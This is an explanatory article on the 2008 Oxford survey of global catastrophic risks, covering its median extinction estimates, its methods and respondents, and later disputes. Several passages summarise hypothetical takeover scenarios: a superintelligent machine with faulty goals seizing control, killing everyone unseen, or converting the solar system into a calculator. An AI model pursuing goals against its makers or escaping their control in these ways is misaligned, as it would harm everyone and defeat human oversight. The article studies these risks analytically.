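# Early expert surveys that ranked superintelligent AI among extinction risks, before 2015

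## Extinction risk, superintelligent AI and asking experts for probabilities

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford about the chance that various disasters would kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. Their median estimate for human extinction through superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for weapons made by molecular nanotechnology and higher than for wars or engineered pandemics.

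The Future of Humanity Institute, which held the conference, was a multidisciplinary research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy and its James Martin 21st Century School. The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Existential Risk* entry dates it from 2005 to 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it, and catastrophic risk was one of its four research programmes. On the first evening of the conference, the institute launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom had edited with the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. Earlier books on the subject each had a single author. According to Baum's (2009) review in the journal *Risk Analysis*, this one had 25 authors and 22 chapters, 13 of which each covered a single danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the chapter on AI, and Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder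 wrote the one on nanotechnology. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) lists all three as speakers.

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) covered very different dangers together in *Global Catastrophic Risks* because attention is scarce and prevention costs money, which makes it necessary to compare the risks. They warned that people who study dangers one at a time may fix on whichever currently captures the public or expert imagination. Asking the same people the same question about each danger is an inexpensive way to start comparing them.

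### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all humans, while a global catastrophe can be far less severe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic count an event with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage. They deliberately left the range in between vague. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 qualifies because it killed at least 20 to 50 million people, but it came nowhere near causing extinction, since only about 2 to 3% of those who fell ill died. The lowest severity threshold in the 2008 Oxford survey, one million deaths, is within the vague range, so a respondent could think such an event very likely without expecting one that clearly counts as a global catastrophe.

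In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the plainest case, but the second half of the definition can apply even if nobody dies. Bostrom's example is a world government, inspired by religion or ecology, that uses surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible and then stops technological progress for good. The loss of potential must be permanent. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as an endurable disaster because humanity could recover from it.

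Conversely, humans could in theory go extinct without Earth-originating intelligence ending for good. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that if humans died out tomorrow, Earth would stay habitable for about a billion years, during which another intelligent species might evolve, though nothing guarantees that one would. Philosophers have still not settled how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to and went through several rival definitions.

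The difference affects what the 5% for AI covers. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence both among the "bangs", sudden disasters that end intelligent life, and among the "shrieks", futures in which advanced civilisation survives but realises only a sliver of what was possible and desirable, for instance because a machine with faulty goals has taken control. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about numbers killed, so the answers would not include a takeover that left people alive, even if it was permanent.

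### Why extinction has no frequency record

For some dangers, a count of past events gives a usable probability. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least one kilometre across strikes the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which can be checked against the record of craters. At that rate, the chance of such an impact in a given century is about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The chance of extinction by impact must be lower, because a body that could kill everyone would probably have to be between three and ten kilometres across.

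Human extinction offers nothing to count. It has never happened, and the tempting inference, that it must therefore be improbable, runs into what students of the subject call an observation selection effect: some evidence can only ever look one way, because nobody would exist to see it look otherwise. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that disasters which wipe out intelligent species are common in the universe and that they are rare. Write E for the observation "our own ancestors survived". By Bayes' rule,

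P(common | E) / P(rare | E) = [P(E | common) / P(E | rare)] × [P(common) / P(rare)].

Every observer on every planet will observe E, whichever hypothesis is true. Both probabilities in the first bracket on the right are therefore 1, and observing E does not change the odds. Bostrom thought other facts might still be informative, such as how far a species has developed by the time it asks the question. But using them would require a theory of which observers to count, and no such theory existed in 2002.

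Even if humanity's long survival did show that volcanoes and comets seldom wipe out a species like ours, it would be no evidence about the risk from machines that nobody has yet built. Humans have lived with natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but with artificial ones for a few decades at most, which led Bostrom to place the gravest risks of the next century or two among the products of civilisation.

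That leaves what Bostrom and Cirkovic call "plausibility arguments, analogies, and subjective judgement". The Neanderthals are one analogy. They made composite tools and went extinct, quite likely because *Homo sapiens* outcompeted them. Their disappearance shows that an intelligent species can go extinct, but no one can turn it into a percentage risk of extinction before 2100.

Models look more promising, and for experiments in particle accelerators physicists have offered detailed arguments that disaster is all but impossible. At the conference Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg explained why such results need care. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", and the full probability is

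P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In a made-up example, a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the probability of the disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Both of the numbers used to get that risk are matters of judgement, so estimating the risk requires judgement even where a good model exists.

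Bostrom's "direct" method for estimating existential risk as a whole relies almost entirely on judgement. The analyst lists the ways things could go wrong, gives each a probability, and subtracts the sum from one to get the chance of success. The subtraction is exact only if no two of the disasters can both occur. Two independent dangers at 10% each leave an 81% chance of escaping both, while subtraction gives 80%. In the 2008 book, the legal scholar Richard Posner proposed inferring a probability from what governments spend. If a society spends one million dollars a year to guard against a billion dollars of damage, it acts as though the yearly risk were about one in 1,000. This figure reflects present policy, which may be badly wrong, and Posner's purpose was to catch cases where it is.

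A probability of this kind, such as the 5% for superintelligent AI, expresses how strongly a person believes something on the evidence available. Bostrom and Cirkovic compare it to the danger of a cave that may or may not hold a lion. If the cave is empty, there was never any objective danger, but someone who cannot tell has good reason to stay out.

### Ways of asking

Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for probabilities that data or models cannot supply. Its forms differ mainly in how many people answer and what happens afterward.

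In the simplest method, a single author studies the question and publishes an estimate. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, in his opinion, putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided". He gave no deadline in that passage. In *The Future of Humanity* in 2009, he restated the figure as one for "this century" and added that authors who think the threats are severe are presumably more likely to write about them.

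A one-off survey, such as the 2008 Oxford survey, collects a single answer from each of many people and summarises the spread. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many forecasters and scores them for accuracy, which is straightforward for next year's election but much harder for the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute applied the tournament format to extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022.

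Methods for eliciting expert judgment already existed in 2008, but the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* said little about them. Baum called the lack of techniques such as expert elicitation and Delphi its "most glaring" omission in method. The editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, did discuss the World Economic Forum's 2007 report, which ranked global risks by the opinions of business leaders, economists and academics. They complained that several of the risks were so poorly defined that the answers were hard to interpret. One risk was defined partly as obesity, diabetes and heart disease becoming "widespread", which by most standards they already were. They concluded that anyone who wants to rank risks must first define them clearly. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey report, published the same year, uses the terms "superintelligent AI" and "molecular nanotech weapons" without defining them.

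### What the two technologies meant in 2008

Their meaning has to be inferred from what this circle of people was writing at the time. Molecular nanotechnology was a proposal for machines that would build things atom by atom, and had little to do with the fine powders and coatings already called nanotechnology. Its central device was the assembler, which Bostrom described as a machine that could make a large range of rigid objects to atomic precision, given a design, some chemicals and energy. K. Eric Drexler had popularized the idea in the 1980s with *Engines of Creation*, which Bostrom cites for the claim that nanotechnology might yield weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs.

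The worst case was a bacterium-sized robot that could feed on organic matter and copy itself until it had consumed the biosphere. Bostrom thought such a replicator would be considerably easier to design than a defence against it, and he put its deliberate misuse first on his 2002 list of extinction scenarios. He also took seriously an argument that two rival powers with this technology would have strong reasons both to build up arms and to strike first. He worried less about an accidental release, the "gray goo" of popular accounts, because engineers could make replicators depend on some rare chemical or keep them in sealed containers. Sandberg and Bostrom kept this distinction by asking separately about nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents.

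In 2009, Bostrom described superintelligent AI as "far more effective than human brains in all intellectual endeavors", including strategy and invention. A program that beat everyone at chess would not have qualified. In his chapter, Yudkowsky mostly tries to stop readers from imagining superintelligent AI as something similarly narrow, like a bookish prodigy. He describes the gap between the village idiot and Einstein as a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. A machine beyond that dot might surpass people at persuasion and long-term planning as much as at mathematics.

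*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the usual account of how a machine would become superintelligent to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to improve their own intelligence. Each improvement would lead to more, and machines would soon far surpass human ability. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". The hypothesis is about speed once the process starts, so a person could accept it and still think the start is a century away.

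Under this argument, a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. Yudkowsky argued that great ability implies no particular goal, good or bad, and that the danger lay in what the machine's makers had actually built into it. He called it philosophical failure if they chose a goal that turned out to be worthless or harmful, and technical failure if they chose well but wrote code that pursued something else. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, a system given a mathematical problem converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky thought a likely cause of such an accident was a team that kept adding algorithms because they worked, without understanding how the combined system worked, and still trusted that it would be friendly. His chapter also presents AI as a possible remedy for the other dangers, and Bostrom wanted superintelligence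 to arrive before nanotechnology for that reason.

All of this was hypothetical, and the people involved said so. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that AI was "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk", although they thought it was arguably the main challenge to humanity's future over the long term. In an interview published two weeks before the conference, *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* (Patterson 2008), Bostrom named nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social collapse as the leading dangers of the near and middle term, and put superintelligent machines among the technologies "that we might develop". A respondent who wrote 5% was therefore combining the probability that someone would build such a machine before 2100 with the probability that it would then kill everybody. A 50% chance of the machine and a 10% chance of disaster if it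 were built give 5%, but so do a 10% chance of the machine and a 50% chance of disaster. A respondent who believed the second would have been far more frightened of the technology itself.

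## The 2008 Oxford survey: what was asked and answered

The Future of Humanity Institute circulated an informal survey at the July 2008 conference, which the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page describes as a meeting of scholars from many disciplines. The website for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book lists the five-page report of the results as the institute's first research report.

The survey covered eight kinds of disaster that might strike before 2100. For each one, respondents estimated the chance of at least one million deaths, at least one billion deaths, and human extinction. They also estimated the chance of extinction from any cause. Sandberg and Bostrom reported the median, or middle, answer to each question. The table keeps their order, and its second column shows which deaths each question counted.

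| Danger | Deaths counted | A million or more deaths | A billion or more deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made by molecular nanotechnology | Number killed | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | Total | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wars of every kind, civil wars included | Total | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemics | Single biggest only | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | Total | 30% | 10% | 1% |
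| Nanotechnology accidents | Single biggest only | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics | Single biggest only | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | Total | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause, before 2100 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 19% |

### The three severity thresholds

A disaster that kills everyone also kills a million people and a billion people, so a consistent respondent's numbers never rise from left to right. Subtracting each number from the one before it gives the chance of a disaster whose death toll falls between the two thresholds. Someone whose answers matched all the medians for nuclear wars would see a 20% chance that they kill between a million and a billion people, a 9% chance that they kill more than a billion but leave survivors, and a 1% chance of extinction. For superintelligent AI, the corresponding chances are 5%, 0% and 5%.

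These are group medians, and perhaps no participant held exactly these views. But the equal AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction fit what participants heard in Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk on AI. Reason's *The End of Humanity* (2008), by the magazine's science correspondent Ronald Bailey, whose travel the institute paid for, describes the talk. Yudkowsky said that an unfriendly machine would kill humanity off without a final battle, and that nobody could hide because it could find people anywhere. It is hard to see how such a disaster would kill a billion people and then stop.

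In the talk on nuclear war, Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation concerned with nuclear weapons, estimated that if the United States and Russia fired most of their arsenals, 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians would die immediately. Even the upper figures add up to 286 million. The toll would reach a billion only if the war involved other countries or people kept dying afterwards. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post from the week after the conference, Sandberg wrote that recent simulations of nuclear winter had made nuclear war look more dangerous again, and that the deaths in them came from famine after crops failed. Sandberg and Bostrom's label does not specify whether famine deaths count as deaths "in" a nuclear war. A respondent who left them out would have had little reason to put the chance of a billion deaths at 10%.

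According to Bailey, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could cause human extinction. The median respondent still put the chance of extinction at 1% from nuclear war and 0.03% from nuclear terrorism.

The survey's two lower thresholds, a million and a billion deaths, are so far apart that an answer at the million mark does not distinguish a bad civil war from a world war. On its conference website, the Future of Humanity Institute listed past catastrophes that had each killed more than 10 million people, including the Black Death in Europe, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and the two World Wars. All of these fall between the two thresholds.

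### Totals and single events

Respondents estimated total deaths over the whole period for wars, nuclear wars, nuclear terrorism and superintelligent AI, but only deaths from the single biggest event for engineered pandemics, natural pandemics and nanotechnology accidents. The label for nanotechnology weapons includes neither "total" nor "single biggest", though "number killed by" reads most naturally as a total.

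The difference in wording matters most at the lowest threshold. Between 2008 and 2100, wars would need to kill only about 11,000 people a year on average to reach a total of one million, so the 98% for war is close to a prediction that the world will not become peaceful. Ten civil wars with 200,000 deaths each would pass the threshold, but ten natural pandemics of the same size would not, because no single pandemic would reach a million deaths. The 98% for wars and the 60% for natural pandemics are therefore answers to different kinds of question. The wording matters much less for extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once.

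Some of the categories also overlap. Every nuclear war is a war, so its victims belong in two rows. The same is true of people killed when a state uses nanotechnology weapons or an engineered virus against an enemy. Nuclear terrorism is harder to classify. William Potter of the Monterey Institute of International Studies, who spoke on the subject at the conference, discussed it again at a workshop in Oxford the day after the conference closed. Tickell (2008) reports in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* that Potter found it implausible that terrorists could threaten human extinction by nuclear means in the near term. But he warned that they might trick a nuclear command system into registering an enemy attack. If a government then launched its missiles, one respondent could count the dead under terrorism, another under nuclear war and a third under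 both.

The survey listed nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents separately but had only one row for AI, which could cover both a machine that escaped its makers' control and one that a government deliberately used against its enemies. Comparing the 5% for AI with the 5% for nanotechnology weapons may therefore compare the risk from one whole technology with the risk from only one use of another. Adding the figure for nanotechnology accidents would put nanotechnology slightly ahead, but medians cannot safely be added.

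They cannot, as the overall figure of 19% helps to show. Imagine again a single person who held every median, and leave out nuclear war because the row for all wars already includes it. If the seven remaining dangers were independent, the chance that at least one of them caused extinction would be

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 15.6%.

That would leave about 3.4 percentage points for everything not on the list. The figure is plausible, but it isn't based on any one person's answers. The respondent with the median overall estimate may have given quite different numbers for the separate dangers.

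### The deadline

Sandberg and Bostrom's opening paragraph applies the phrase "before 2100" to all the types of disaster in the survey. The date appears again in the label for overall extinction risk but not in the other eight labels, which has led to disagreement about whether those eight estimates have a time frame. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 claims about the probability of existential hazards in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. According to Aird (2020), who compiled a public spreadsheet of such estimates, they say in their appendix that the predictions for individual risks had no time frame. Aird thinks this is a mistake, though he is not certain, and Sandberg and Bostrom's opening paragraph supports him.

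The numbers would be nearly impossible to interpret without a deadline. In his blog post, Sandberg gives the example of a giant meteor, which has a tiny chance of striking in any one year but is pretty certain to strike eventually if nobody stops it.

With a deadline, it is possible to convert the overall figure to a yearly rate. If the risk were the same every year for 92 years, a total of 19% would imply a yearly risk of

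1 − (1 − 0.19)^(1/92) ≈ 0.23%,

which is the figure in Aird's spreadsheet. Over a full century, the same rate gives about 20.5%. The assumption of a constant risk is a poor fit for this group, however. Sandberg reported that the dangers that worried people most had a low probability at the time but were likely to grow. Someone who thought so would have put the yearly risk well below 0.23% in 2008 and above it later in the century.

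### The individual answers

An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, with a bar at the median. Sandberg and Bostrom moved each dot slightly so that identical answers would not hide one another. The plots cover all eight disasters at all three thresholds, and the overall risk of extinction.

The plots matter because a median does not show how closely respondents agreed. If 13 people give a median answer of 5%, all of them may have answered close to 5%, or six may have answered less than 0.1%, one 5% and six more than 50%. Sandberg and Bostrom give no range, quartiles or other numerical measure of spread, so readers can judge how far the respondents disagreed only from the dots on the plots.

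The number of dots for a question is the number of people who answered it, which may be smaller than the number who returned the survey, because the authors left out blanks. Since the dots are all grey, readers cannot follow one person from one plot to the next. They therefore cannot tell whether the people most worried about AI were also the most worried about nanotechnology, or whether anyone's separate estimates were consistent with their overall figure.

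### Risks that respondents added

Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend the eight disasters to include all the biggest risks, and they invited respondents to name others that they considered significant. Several people named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, ecological or resource crunches, and "other risks", some of them specified and some unknowable. Other suggestions were:

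- asteroid and comet impacts
- bad crisis management
- high-tech attacks on societies that depend on brittle computer systems
- contamination from returning space probes
- electromagnetic pulses, which can disable electronics
- genocide and other mass killing by governments
- physics experiments
- a decline in quality assurance

The published results include no probabilities for these. Asteroids are missing from the ranking because they were not on the form, so their absence does not show that participants thought an impact was less likely than nuclear terrorism to cause extinction.

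Sandberg's blog post gives some idea of how the wider discussion treated the additions. He wrote that nobody took physics disasters seriously and that astronomical threats seemed to be receding, with a few possible exceptions. He called climate change far "milder" than most of the disasters discussed, although it might make other risks worse. A respondent could agree with all of this and still add climate change to the form, since the invitation covered significant global catastrophic risks, not only possible causes of extinction.

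Sandberg took the unknown threats more seriously. He listed the top existential concerns at the conference as bioweapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody had thought of yet. His argument for including them starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. If disasters explain that absence, they must be very large and hard to predict, even for a civilisation that suspects they are coming, or some civilisations would have avoided them. But there may be no aliens for some reason other than disasters. His list also differs from the survey's ranking, in which war had a higher median for extinction than engineered pandemics.

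The survey measured disasters by the number of deaths, so totalitarian government was an awkward addition. Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told the conference that nanotechnology could lead to a world dictatorship and that "we could all be enslaved".

### Advice to policymakers

Respondents also suggested policies, and largely agreed on nuclear weapons. Several argued for disarmament, or at least for cutting the number of weapons below the level that could cause an existential catastrophe. They also wanted smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and arsenals that were harder to launch by accident. Potter's figures, as reported by Bailey, show why the uranium worried them. A crude bomb would take about 40 kilograms, and the world held about 1,700 tons, enough for more than 40,000 such bombs.

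Respondents discussed international governance, legislation and enforcement for biotechnology. One proposal was a global body to study and act on catastrophic risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, or on the UN climate convention. Respondents also showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and in unbiased systems for detecting threats early, such as asteroids and groups seeking weapons of mass destruction.

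Some respondents proposed that governments avoid funding AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human cognition. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the technologies would end up in the right hands and could help against other catastrophes, and so that people would understand the risks. The survey report does not give the reasoning behind either position, but some arguments in the talks bear on both. Yudkowsky argued that someone was essentially certain to build AI, because nobody could control the spread of the computers it required. If so, a government that refused to fund it would only leave the work to others. But he also said that there would be only one chance to get it right and that picking out a friendly design was a hard and unsolved problem, which is a reason not to hurry. He recommended mathematical research on how to make an AI friendly. Treder and his colleague Chris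 Phoenix asked for research on nanotechnology, and Phoenix thought it urgent to find out whether attack would be easier than defence.

Other respondents recommended raising awareness, studying cyber security, changing patterns of energy use, making societies more resilient and preparing for whole categories of disaster at once. Some suggested refuges. Sandberg explained in his post that an isolated underground shelter might do a lot for the survival of the species, but its costs would be visible and most of the time it would do nothing visibly useful. He wondered whether it might be better to ensure that remote nomadic peoples stayed self-sufficient.

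The next day's workshop produced recommendations for the British government that match some of this advice. They included more work against the spread of highly enriched uranium and an international process for assessing the risks of new biotechnologies. None mentioned AI or nanotechnology, although Yudkowsky, Phoenix and Treder were present. The workshop also urged governments to assess catastrophic risks with better forecasting methods, such as prediction markets and Delphi panels, and to watch for cognitive biases. The survey had not used such methods, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take its results "with a grain of salt".

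### What is missing from the published results

Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents or the response rate. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, the post that introduced his spreadsheet, Aird notes that the appendix by Beard and colleagues puts the number of respondents at only 13. If that is right and everyone answered the AI question, the 5% is the seventh-highest answer, and two or three more respondents could have moved it noticeably. Sandberg and Bostrom also omit the respondents' professions and fields, so nobody can work out how many of the people behind the AI estimate knew anything about AI.

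There is no record of when or how people filled in the form. Someone who answered before Yudkowsky's talk had different information from someone who answered after it. Beard and colleagues point out that it is hard to ensure that people completing a survey at a conference do not influence one another. The published results do not include the questionnaire, so the labels Sandberg and Bostrom used are the best available evidence of what respondents read.

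The label for AI doesn't specify what counts as a death "by" superintelligent AI. A machine that set out to kill people would clearly qualify. It is less clear which category should include deaths from a war in which a superintelligent system planned one side's attacks, or from a virus it designed for terrorists. Read broadly, the AI row could include much of the risk from war and engineered pandemics, but read narrowly, it would cover little beyond a machine acting against its makers' wishes.

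The survey had no question about the chance that anyone would build superintelligent AI before 2100. Adding one would have helped, but only if the organisers had kept each person's answers together. Beard and colleagues warn that group medians do not combine as one person's probabilities should. Suppose three respondents put the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI at 80%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 10%, 20% and 1%. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. Multiplying each respondent's own two answers instead gives 8%, 10% and 0.1%, and the median of those is 8%.

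## Who answered, and in what sense they were experts

Sandberg and Bostrom did not name the respondents, so the closest thing to a list of attendees is the conference timetable. It scheduled 21 talks by 24 speakers, plus an opening by Bostrom and a closing by Cirkovic (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008). Any of these 26 people may have filled in the survey, and so may other attendees.

### The speakers

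Six of the talks were about dangers on the form.

| Danger on the form | Speaker | Time of the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | John Oxford, virologist, St Bartholomew's Hospital, London | Saturday, 2.10 pm |
| Engineered pandemics | Ali Nouri, Princeton University | Saturday, 3.05 pm |
| Nuclear wars | Joseph Cirincione, Ploughshares Fund | Saturday, 4.00 pm |
| Nuclear terrorism | William Potter, Monterey Institute, and Gary Ackerman, University of Maryland | Saturday, 5.00 pm |
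| Superintelligent AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute | Sunday, 10.25 am |
| Nanotechnology weapons and accidents | Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Sunday, 11.35 am |
| Wars of every kind | No talk | |

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, came closest to covering war in general. According to the abstracts of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, he argued in his talk on social collapse that most of the expected harm from wars comes from extreme ones that kill most people on Earth.

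Eight talks covered subjects that were not on the survey form. Four were about space, and they took up half of Saturday's programme. David Morrison of NASA and William Napier of Cardiff University spoke on asteroids and comets, Arnon Dar of the Technion in Israel on exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, and Fred Adams on how the universe will run down over trillions of years. Michelangelo Mangano of the CERN physics laboratory discussed fears about particle accelerators, Dave Frame of Oxford discussed climate change, and the geneticist Christopher Wills discussed how quickly living systems recover from an ecological catastrophe. The keynote speaker, Sir Crispin Tickell, worried mainly about population, resources and the climate. Morrison and Napier worked on a danger whose frequency scientists can measure, but the form had no row for it, so if they answered, they were estimating risks outside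 their own field.

The other seven talks were about catastrophes in general. Jonathan Wiener of Duke University, then president of the Society for Risk Analysis, explained why rare disasters give politicians so little warning. Peter Taylor described how insurers model extreme losses. Two speakers were wary of prophecy. James Hughes, a bioethicist, spoke about the habits of mind that secular doomsayers share with religious ones, and Steve Rayner, who directed the James Martin Institute at Oxford, spoke about the social conditions that make predictions of catastrophe believable. The seven also include Hanson's talk and the one by Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg on mistaken calculations.

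The last of the seven was also by Yudkowsky, the only person who gave two talks. On Friday morning he argued that people should analyse the end of the world as they would a Moon landing, and not treat it as a "wondrous tale to be told". His talk on AI came two days later, so anyone who attended throughout had already heard him on how to think about extinction.

No speaker came from an AI laboratory or a computer science department. The audience heard about AI only from Yudkowsky, whose employer existed to work on the danger he was describing. Cirincione was no more neutral, since his foundation campaigned against nuclear weapons. But listeners could check his casualty figures against known arsenals and city populations, while they had no similar way to check Yudkowsky's argument.

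The organisers also knew many of the speakers well. Hughes (2008) wrote in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* that the meeting was meant to bring together some contributors to the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Hughes ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Bostrom, Cirkovic and Treder also had positions. Hillerbrand, Ord, Sandberg and Taylor had posts at the Future of Humanity Institute. Six of the 24 speakers thus shared an institute with one of the organisers. There is nothing improper in that, and a new field has few people to invite.

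### The audience

People could attend without an invitation. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Registration Form* (2008) offered places for a fee, reduced to £40 for students who could prove their status. A student's survey answers counted as much toward the median as those of the president of the Society for Risk Analysis.

The organisers published no attendance figure. Ronald Bailey described a "small, and rather dapper audience" on the opening evening in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*. Some of the audience may have come from a mailing list for transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human abilities. In June 2008 a notice on that list, headed *ExtroBritannia's June event*, advertised a free meeting to preview the Oxford conference, with "malevolent super-AI" among the risks for discussion. Some of the list's readers had probably thought about superintelligence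 for years. Nobody knows how many of them went to Oxford, or whether any filled in the form.

Tickell's record of the workshop on the following day gives a fuller list of names. It lists 28 participants, of whom 17 had spoken at the conference or had opened or closed it. Yudkowsky was the only one from an organisation devoted to AI, so AI specialists are unlikely to have dominated the conference. But the workshop was a separate event with its own guests, including civil servants, and its list does not show who answered the survey.

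If Beard and colleagues are right that only 13 people responded, at least half of the 26 people on the timetable did not, even if every respondent came from that group. The medians therefore reflect only people who chose to come to Oxford and then chose to answer.

There may have been a third filter on individual questions. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers, and they warned that some might have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". This could matter a good deal for AI, which an astronomer might have thought too fanciful to estimate. Suppose ten of the 13 respondents answered the AI question and three left it blank because they saw no risk. The median of the ten answers would lie midway between the fifth and sixth lowest. Counting the blanks as zeros would lower it to the fourth lowest of the ten.

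### Three kinds of expertise

A person can be an expert on one danger, on comparing dangers, or on forecasting, and may have one of these skills without the others. Morrison was an expert on one danger, asteroids. He could tell the conference that astronomers had already catalogued more than 80% of the most dangerous ones near the Earth, but that does not help anyone judge whether an engineered virus is more likely than a nuclear war to kill a billion people.

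Sandberg and Bostrom put every question to every participant, which gave the ranking a common scale. If they had asked each specialist only about his own subject, a cautious virologist might have called a remote possibility 1%, and an astronomer used to very small numbers might have called an equally remote one 0.01%. The ranking would then have reflected the habits of two professions. But asking everyone meant that most answers about any one danger came from people who did not study it. Even if Yudkowsky answered, his was one of perhaps 13 answers, and the median would have been the same whether he wrote 10% or 90%.

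Several people at the conference did compare risks for a living, including Wiener and Taylor, an adviser to the Lloyd's insurance market. *The end of the world is not nigh*, Brooks's (2008) report on the conference for *New Scientist*, quotes Taylor on the worst accidents that biotechnology or nanotechnology might cause. Insurers had "no way of estimating" how often these would happen or how bad they would be, so they refused to cover them. Bostrom told Brooks that nobody had ever properly assessed the full range of catastrophic risks, and that the biggest questions had been left to "journalists and retired physicists". If so, the respondents had hardly any established expertise in comparing such dangers to draw on.

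Forecasting is the easiest of the three to test, because past predictions can be checked against what happened. The survey report does not give anyone's forecasting record, and there is no sign that the organisers asked. For the XPT, fourteen years later, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people with measured forecasting records as well as specialists. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two would have been some evidence, though weak, of skill at predicting 2100.

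In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg wrote that nearly every disagreement at the conference was about some kind of probability. Participants could agree on how many warheads Russia had and still disagree about the chance that anyone would fire them. Sandberg also warned that people asked for likelihoods may mix up "probability with concern". This is a particular risk at a meeting that everyone attends out of concern.

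The most important skill for ranking risks is comparing them. Some people at the conference had that skill, though their field barely existed, and many others specialized in a single danger. The only AI specialist there knew the arguments that AI is dangerous better than he knew the daily work of building AI systems.

### The dispute on LessWrong

In 2010 the Oxford survey came up on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded, in the comments on a post titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* The post's author complained that no third party had examined the case made by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), and asked why people such as Hanson were not using all their influence to warn the world if the danger was real. One commenter offered the survey as an estimate from elsewhere.

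Others objected that people who go to a conference on global catastrophes already think such catastrophes likely. On this view, the respondents were far more pessimistic than most people, and readers should discount their estimates accordingly.

The defenders replied that most of those attending were not "AI types". They worked on asteroids, nuclear weapons, diseases or the costs and benefits of policy, and their median estimate for extinction from AI was still more than a quarter of their median for extinction from all causes. The defenders also argued that many people dismiss AI risk without thinking about it, and that estimates rise as people learn more. Perhaps those at the conference gave high numbers because they knew the most.

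#### Did people who expected doom select themselves?

A recent study shows how strong self-selection can be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. About 180 people came, 129 answered a questionnaire beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. The analysis covers the 89 who did both.

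One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered nearly the same question, with a median of 5%. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since the Harvard group was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Some may also come from the answer bands and from more than two years of rapid progress in AI. But 93% of the Harvard group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll. Kestin and Soares think their sample was probably self-selected, and this difference strongly supports that.

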